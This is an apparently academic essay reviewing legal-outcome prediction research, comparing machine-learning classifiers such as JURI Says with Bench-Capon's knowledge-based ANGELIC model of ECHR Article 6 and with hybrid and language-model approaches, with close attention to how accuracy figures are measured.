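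Medvedeva, Vols and Wieling first defended using the facts section, arguing that the facts stay the same once the court has accepted a case. A year later they were more cautious, and with Xiao Xu they built a public website, JURI Says, which used a document from much earlier in the proceedings. After accepting a complaint as formally valid, the court often sends the government concerned a summary of the facts with some questions. In *JURI SAYS*, Medvedeva, Xu and colleagues (2020) explain that they chose these summaries because the text of a final judgment may reflect its outcome. Each month they trained a new model on everything up to the previous month and compared its predictions with the court's latest decisions. They reported an accuracy of 75%.

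The site's later record was much worse. Collenette and colleagues report that by late July 2022 its accuracy was 59.1% since launch and 55.9% over the most recent year, which appear to be the latest published figures. They see the decline as a further sign that historical data is a poor guide where law keeps changing. If they are right, retraining is not enough to answer Bench-Capon, because JURI Says was retrained every month.

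There is reason to doubt that changes in the law caused most of the decline. The monthly figure was 87.2% in January 2021, 48.9% that November and 76.9% the following February, and human rights law does not change and change back in a year. *JURI SAYS*, an outside review by the law and computing research project COHUBICOL, also notes that the two kinds of score may not be comparable. The test in the published paper seems to have had equal numbers of violations and non-violations, while the website's test had whatever mix the court decided that month. Part of the fall may therefore come from a change in the test. The 59.1% is also hard to interpret without knowing how often the court found a violation, since always predicting the more common outcome might have done as well.

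The live record is still the closest evidence here to a real forecast, and it does not support the idea that this kind of program was ready for use. But it also does not show that prediction must fail as the law changes. Encoded rules go out of date too, as Collenette and colleagues accept, and someone has to notice and correct them.

### Errors and bias in past decisions

Bench-Capon's last objection to learning from past decisions is that many of them are wrong. He cites research on the Dutch General Assistance Act which suggested that more than 20% of decisions were typically mistaken, and a 2004 British parliamentary report that gave an error rate of 50% for Disability Living Allowance. If half the decisions in a training set are wrong, a program that predicts them all will have an accuracy score of 100% even though half its answers are wrong.

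Bench-Capon thinks GOFAIL suffers less from this because it draws on leading cases, which senior judges have time to think about and other lawyers then examine closely. That is a fair point about appeal courts, but he also says that easy cases do not really need support, which seems wrong given the benefit figures. Most of the errors are in routine decisions, and a British program of the 1980s that forecast retirement pensions by applying encoded rules greatly reduced such mistakes.

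Another difficulty is that if past judges were biased, a program has to copy their bias to predict their decisions well, and nobody wants a biased program. Bench-Capon's example is Compas, software that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Compas had marked 45% of black defendants and 24% of white defendants as likely to do so.

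The company behind Compas replied that a high score meant about the same thing for both groups, because black and white defendants with the same score went on to reoffend at similar rates. Both sides can be right. Suppose 50 out of 100 people in one group reoffend and 20 out of 100 in another, and that 60% of the people a program flags in each group do reoffend. If it flags 50 people in the first group, 20 of them are false alarms, which is 40% of the 50 who did not reoffend. If it flags 20 in the second group, 8 are false alarms, or 10% of the 80 who did not reoffend. The program could equalise both measures by flagging fewer people in the first group, but it would then miss a much larger share of the reoffenders there than in the second. When groups reoffend at different rates, any program that raises false alarms involves a trade-off like this, so people must decide which kind of fairness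 matters more.

Compas is also an awkward example for Bench-Capon because it estimates what defendants will do, not what judges will decide. Its errors show that a program can treat groups differently without anyone having written a rule requiring it to, but not that a program has learned prejudice from judgments.

Bench-Capon claims that GOFAIL avoids the problem because people can read its rules and reject the biased ones. In his invented benefit, men had to wait five years longer than women, and anyone who reads that rule can see the difference and object. Britain finished removing the same difference from its state pension in 2018. But the benefit's condition about contributions looks neutral, and it could still exclude more women than men if more women had stopped work to raise children. People would have to look at the decisions, not just the rule, to find that out.

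## Do knowledge-based systems do better in practice?

Knowledge-based systems have much higher published accuracy than outcome-prediction systems. But a person has usually done much of the legal work before a knowledge-based program starts, so the figures measure different things. The clearest example is a model of Article 6, the right to a fair trial, built by Bench-Capon, Joe Collenette and Katie Atkinson. They tested it mostly on cases that Aletras and colleagues had used for their classifier.

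### How an ANGELIC model decides a case

The team used ANGELIC, the Liverpool group's method for encoding an area of case law. It produces an abstract dialectical framework (ADF), a network of statements. Each statement has its own acceptance condition, which depends only on the statements directly below it. In an ANGELIC model the network is a tree, with the verdict at the top, then issues, then factors, and questions at the bottom. A user who knows the case answers each question yes or no, or in some models gives a number between 0 and 1 for matters of degree.

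Some conditions are definitions, in which every item must hold. Others are ranked rules taken from precedents, like the ranking from *Mason*, with a default answer if no rule applies. The default reflects the burden of proof, since it determines which side loses a point that neither has established.

The Article 6 model has 35 questions under five issues: whether the applicant is a victim, whether the complaint is admissible, whether the proceedings were fair and public, whether the applicant was presumed innocent, and whether the applicant had the minimum rights of defence. In the 2023 version, proceedings were fair and public only if they met six requirements:

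- they finished within a reasonable time;
- the court was independent and impartial;
- they were public, unless there was a good reason for privacy;
- there was "equality of arms", a fair balance between the two sides;
- the applicant had access to a court;
- the law was reasonably certain.

*Moser v. Austria* (2006) shows how an answer moves up the tree:

1. The user answers that the Austrian courts neither held a public hearing nor gave judgment publicly, and that nothing justified privacy.
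2. The proceedings therefore fail the requirement of publicity.
3. They were therefore not fair and public.
4. Austria therefore violated Article 6.

The applicant had also been unable to comment on reports that the courts used, so the proceedings failed the equality of arms requirement too. Either failure is enough for a violation.

The program prints its conclusion on every statement, so a user can trace the verdict back to the answers. But some of what it prints rests on assumption, because the person entering the case assumes that nothing went wrong on any matter the judgment does not mention. For example, the output for *Moser*, a child custody dispute, includes the line "Applicant was told what crime they had committed".

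This structure makes the model easier to maintain, because a new precedent usually changes the condition on only one statement. It also lets outsiders find mistakes. The publicity condition printed in 2023 is met only by fully public proceedings or, where there was a reason for privacy, by a private hearing followed by a private judgment. A justified private hearing followed by a public judgment would count as a violation, even though Article 6 allows courts to exclude the public from a trial for good reason and requires them to pronounce judgment publicly. The test cases did not expose this error. So a hand-built model, like the networks of 1993, can score very well with part of the rule wrong, although here anyone who reads the condition can see the problem.

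### The Article 6 tests

Collenette, Atkinson and Bench-Capon first tested the program in *An explainable approach to deducing outcomes in European Court of Human Rights* (2020). They picked ten cases to exercise different parts of it, nine of them from the collection of Aletras and colleagues, and it got all ten right. In 2023 Collenette and colleagues added 30 cases from the same collection, half of them violations, and the program got 29 right. They report 97% accuracy over all 40, compared with 84% for the earlier classifier on Article 6. One case appears in both sets, so there were 39 different cases, but this hardly affects the percentage.

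The mistake was in *Karanović v. Bosnia and Herzegovina*. Whoever entered the case had recorded that the government caused no unreasonable delays, and changing that one answer would have produced the right verdict. Collenette and colleagues blame the description of the case, not the model. They were at least able to find the cause, which would be much harder to do from a list of weighted words.

The main worry is how much the user had already decided. The questions include "Was the case conducted in a reasonable time?" and "Was there equality of arms?", which are often the very points the parties dispute. Someone who has answered them has done most of the judging, and the program only combines the answers. Luck is a lesser worry, even though thirty cases is a small sample, because a program with a true accuracy of 85% would get 29 or more right only about once in twenty attempts.

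Collenette and colleagues reply that someone also has to describe the facts for a machine learning system, and that answering a knowledge-based system's questions takes no more effort. The effort may be no greater, but it is much harder to decide that a case took too long than to record that it took nine years.

The answers also came from published judgments, which give the outcome and the reasons for it. Neither paper mentions hiding the outcomes from the people who entered the cases. The team had also chosen the 30 new cases so that there were 15 of each outcome. The 2016 classifier learned from judgments too, but not from the part announcing the result.

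The program defaults to "no violation", and it was right about all 15 non-violation cases because none of the answers pointed to a violation. A one-line program that reported a violation whenever the user recorded any fault would almost certainly have scored as well. The 97% therefore mainly shows that people can tell from a judgment which requirement the court thought the state had broken. It does not show that the model forecasts better than the classifier. A fair comparison would give both methods the same documents from before the decision and have lawyers who did not know the outcome answer the model's questions.

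*Annotating Legal Cases from the European Court of Human Rights*, by Mumford, Atkinson and Bench-Capon, describes two experiments with students that suggest how much difference this could make. In one, 27 final-year law students read the legal reasoning section of each judgment and marked what the court said there about 23 statements in the Article 6 model. The students agreed with each other 90% of the time. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.57, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

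In the other experiment, 41 students of law or computer science predicted outcomes from the facts alone. Those who had studied the ANGELIC model agreed 71% of the time (kappa 0.26), and the rest agreed 69% of the time (kappa 0.24). So the model barely helped them reach the same answer when they could not see the court's reasoning. The students in the first experiment also had much better training, which explains some of the difference between the two results. Experienced lawyers might do better than either group.

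### What lawyers thought of a related tool

Collenette and colleagues also asked human rights lawyers for their opinions of a different program, which advises whether an application is admissible, that is, whether it meets the formal conditions for the court to consider it. For example, if the applicant is neither a person nor a legal entity, the program advises against applying and gives that reason. It shows only the relevant branch of the tree, because the full output would overwhelm a user without legal training.

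Three lawyers tried a first version of the tool and 14 tried a later one on the web. Nearly all found it useful, and most thought its explanations justified its advice. Some wanted it to cite the leading cases, and one would have preferred a checklist of a page or two. The surveys are a small step towards the expert testing that Bex and Prakken called for, but they recorded lawyers' opinions of the tool without testing whether its advice was right.

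Collenette and colleagues report no accuracy test for this program. A high score could be misleading anyway, because the court rejects about 90% of applications as inadmissible, and a program that always answered "inadmissible" would be right about 90% of the time. Bart Verheij made a similar point in *Artificial Intelligence as Law*, his 2019 address as president of the field's international association. He imagined a machine that finds every defendant guilty, which would be right in 91% of Dutch criminal cases.

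### The cost of describing a case

The claim that GOFAIL programs get more than 90% right has the same weakness as the Article 6 figure. Mumford and colleagues repeat the claim and say that machine learning rarely exceeds 80%. But they also note that in 2009 Ashley and Brüninghaus connected IBP to a program that extracted factors from the text of cases. IBP was right more than 90% of the time when people had identified the factors by hand, but less than 70% of the time when the program extracted them.

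The legal model was the same both times, so the loss came from reading the cases. The result cannot be compared directly with the 79% of Aletras and colleagues, which comes from a different area of law. But it removes most of the reason for thinking that GOFAIL was more accurate at the whole task of predicting a verdict from a text.

Knowledge-based systems face what AI researchers call the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. Prakken (2024), in *On Evaluating Legal-Reasoning Capabilities of Generative AI*, describes it as the difficulty of acquiring enough knowledge and representing it in a form that a machine can use. In legal work, people have to build the model of the law and describe every new case in the model's terms.

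The Liverpool group reduced the effort of building a model by using the court's own guides to Article 6 instead of analysing hundreds of judgments. It also built models for the law firm Weightmans, including one for workers' claims for hearing damage caused by noise. A firm that handles many similar claims can use one model for all of them, but each claim must still be described separately. In 2020 Collenette and colleagues called the time and expertise needed to describe new cases the major drawback of their approach, and proposed using machine learning to do this instead.

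### Hybrid systems

Many researchers in the field have settled on this division of labour. In a hybrid system, a learned program typically handles factor ascription, deciding from the facts which factors are present, and the rest of the reasoning uses explicit legal knowledge. In his address, Verheij called for systems that connect encoded knowledge with machine learning, and that construct and test competing views of a case until they find a good answer. He pointed out that researchers in AI and law already had experience mixing methods, having long combined rules with cases.

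Karl Branting and his colleagues built a hybrid in which one model learns to find the factors and another learns how they lead to outcomes. Mumford and colleagues say it reportedly performs well, though in an area of law where factors are relatively easy to learn. In their own hybrid, only the first of these steps is learned. A version of BERT, a language model from 2018, reads the case and answers the questions at the bottom of the Article 6 tree, and the ANGELIC model works out the verdict. They report better early results than without the legal model, especially with few training cases, but they give no accuracy figures.

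Bench-Capon's objections to machine learning still apply to how a hybrid identifies factors. The hybrid can explain why an unjustified private hearing leads to a violation, but it can't give a legal reason for concluding that the hearing was private or unjustified. Mumford and colleagues hope to help users by showing which parts of the text the language model gave most weight to, but this has some of the same problems as a list of weighted words. Changes in the law also remain a problem, for instance if courts revise what counts as a reasonable time.

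Still, the division makes errors easier to catch. A lawyer can check in a minute or two whether a hearing was public, but would have to work through the whole case to check a bare prediction of "violation". This advantage is smaller for questions that themselves require legal judgement, such as whether a delay was reasonable.

### Language models as readers and rule writers

Large language models could reduce both kinds of work. Researchers have used them to find known factors in case descriptions, discover new ones, and estimate how strongly a factor is present.

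Zhang and Ashley tested whether three small open language models internally represent CATO's 26 factors. They had a language model write thousands of short passages, most of them illustrating a particular factor, and recorded the numbers inside each of the three models as it processed them. A simple classifier trained on those numbers detected almost perfectly whether a passage contained a given factor. But a classifier using only counts of words and word pairs was also almost perfect, so the passages were too easy to classify for the result to show that the models represented any legal concepts.

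Their labelling method is more encouraging. One language model checked each passage against all 26 definitions, and another settled disagreements with the intended label. People who checked 220 passages without seeing the labels agreed with the label on 217. However, Zhang and Ashley had already discarded passages where the models did not confirm the intended factor. Each passage was also only two to four sentences long, while a real judgment runs to many pages and can contain several factors.

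In *Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases*, Fungwacharakorn, Zin and colleagues (2025) tested whether explicit reasoning helps to decide a case once its factors are known. They left earlier cases in ordinary prose and had a language model identify which of the new case's factors appeared in each relevant earlier case. A formal program then treated the earlier cases as arguments that could defeat one another, and worked out the result. They compared this method with giving a language model all the cases in a single prompt.

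The hybrid did better only when the new case had many factors. This is some evidence that explicit reasoning becomes more useful as cases get more complex, but the cases were invented credit-card applications with at most ten factors. The test also favoured the hybrid, because the right answer was defined as whatever the formal program would conclude from a perfect reading of the cases.

Language models can also help write the rules. Billi, Pisano and Sanchi, in *Fighting the Knowledge Representation Bottleneck with Large Language Models* (2024), had GPT-4o turn European legislation into Prolog, the programming language the Liverpool group used for Article 6. The rules were for an existing expert system that helps lawyers with cross-border criminal cases. GPT-4o drafted rules from a few examples, listed possible mistakes in its draft, and corrected the ones a human expert selected.

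All the drafted rules ran, and 23 of their 27 conditions matched the expert's. The differences were mostly minor, such as redundant conditions, but one revision went badly wrong. The law lets a state refuse to hand over one of its own residents if it undertakes to carry out the sentence itself. GPT-4o had included this undertaking as a condition, which the expert had left out as implied. It then flagged its own wording as unclear. Its new version checked whether the offence was on a list consisting of "offence1", "offence2" and "offence3", with a note telling the user to fill in the real offences.

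GPT-4o is long out of date, and newer models probably make fewer mistakes like this. Billi and colleagues concluded that a person must still supervise the work. Explicit rules make that supervision possible. Checking a draft should also take less time than writing one, so language models may weaken the old complaint that GOFAIL costs too much to build.

Prakken sees three remaining uses for explicit models of legal reasoning. They can guide the instructions that people give to language models, provide a standard for judging the output, or do the reasoning themselves while a language model handles the conversation with the user. He notes that a knowledge-based program would score perfectly on formal versions of many tests that language models were failing. But for real cases, a person or a program has to produce the formal version, and that step brought IBP's accuracy below 70%.

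### Bench-Capon's later position

In 2020, the year he published his defence of knowledge-based systems, Bench-Capon already accepted a role for machine learning in deciding cases. In the first Article 6 paper, also from that year, he and his co-authors recommended using it to find factors, and argued that this would keep the benefits of "good old-fashioned AI" while requiring less time and expertise. By 2023 they described a hybrid system as their ultimate aim. He also planned with Mumford and colleagues to use language models to draft case summaries, and they cited research suggesting that GPT-4 might label legal texts as well as competent people do.

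Bench-Capon's last statement on the subject appears to be a handbook chapter, *Computational Models of Legal Argument*, written with Atkinson, Bex, Prakken and Verheij. He started the chapter, contributed until his final weeks, and died while his co-authors were completing it. The chapter repeats the 97% figure for Article 6 but acknowledges that people still had to identify the factors. It also observes that machine learning has itself become "good-old fashioned" since large language models arrived.

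The chapter contains little about what those models can do in law. It describes combining learning and reasoning as an unsolved problem and predicts more research on hybrids. Because it has five authors, it is not a reliable guide to Bench-Capon's own views, but it is consistent with his other late work. He had come to accept that a learned program could identify the factors in a case, but he still held that explicit legal knowledge should determine what follows from them.
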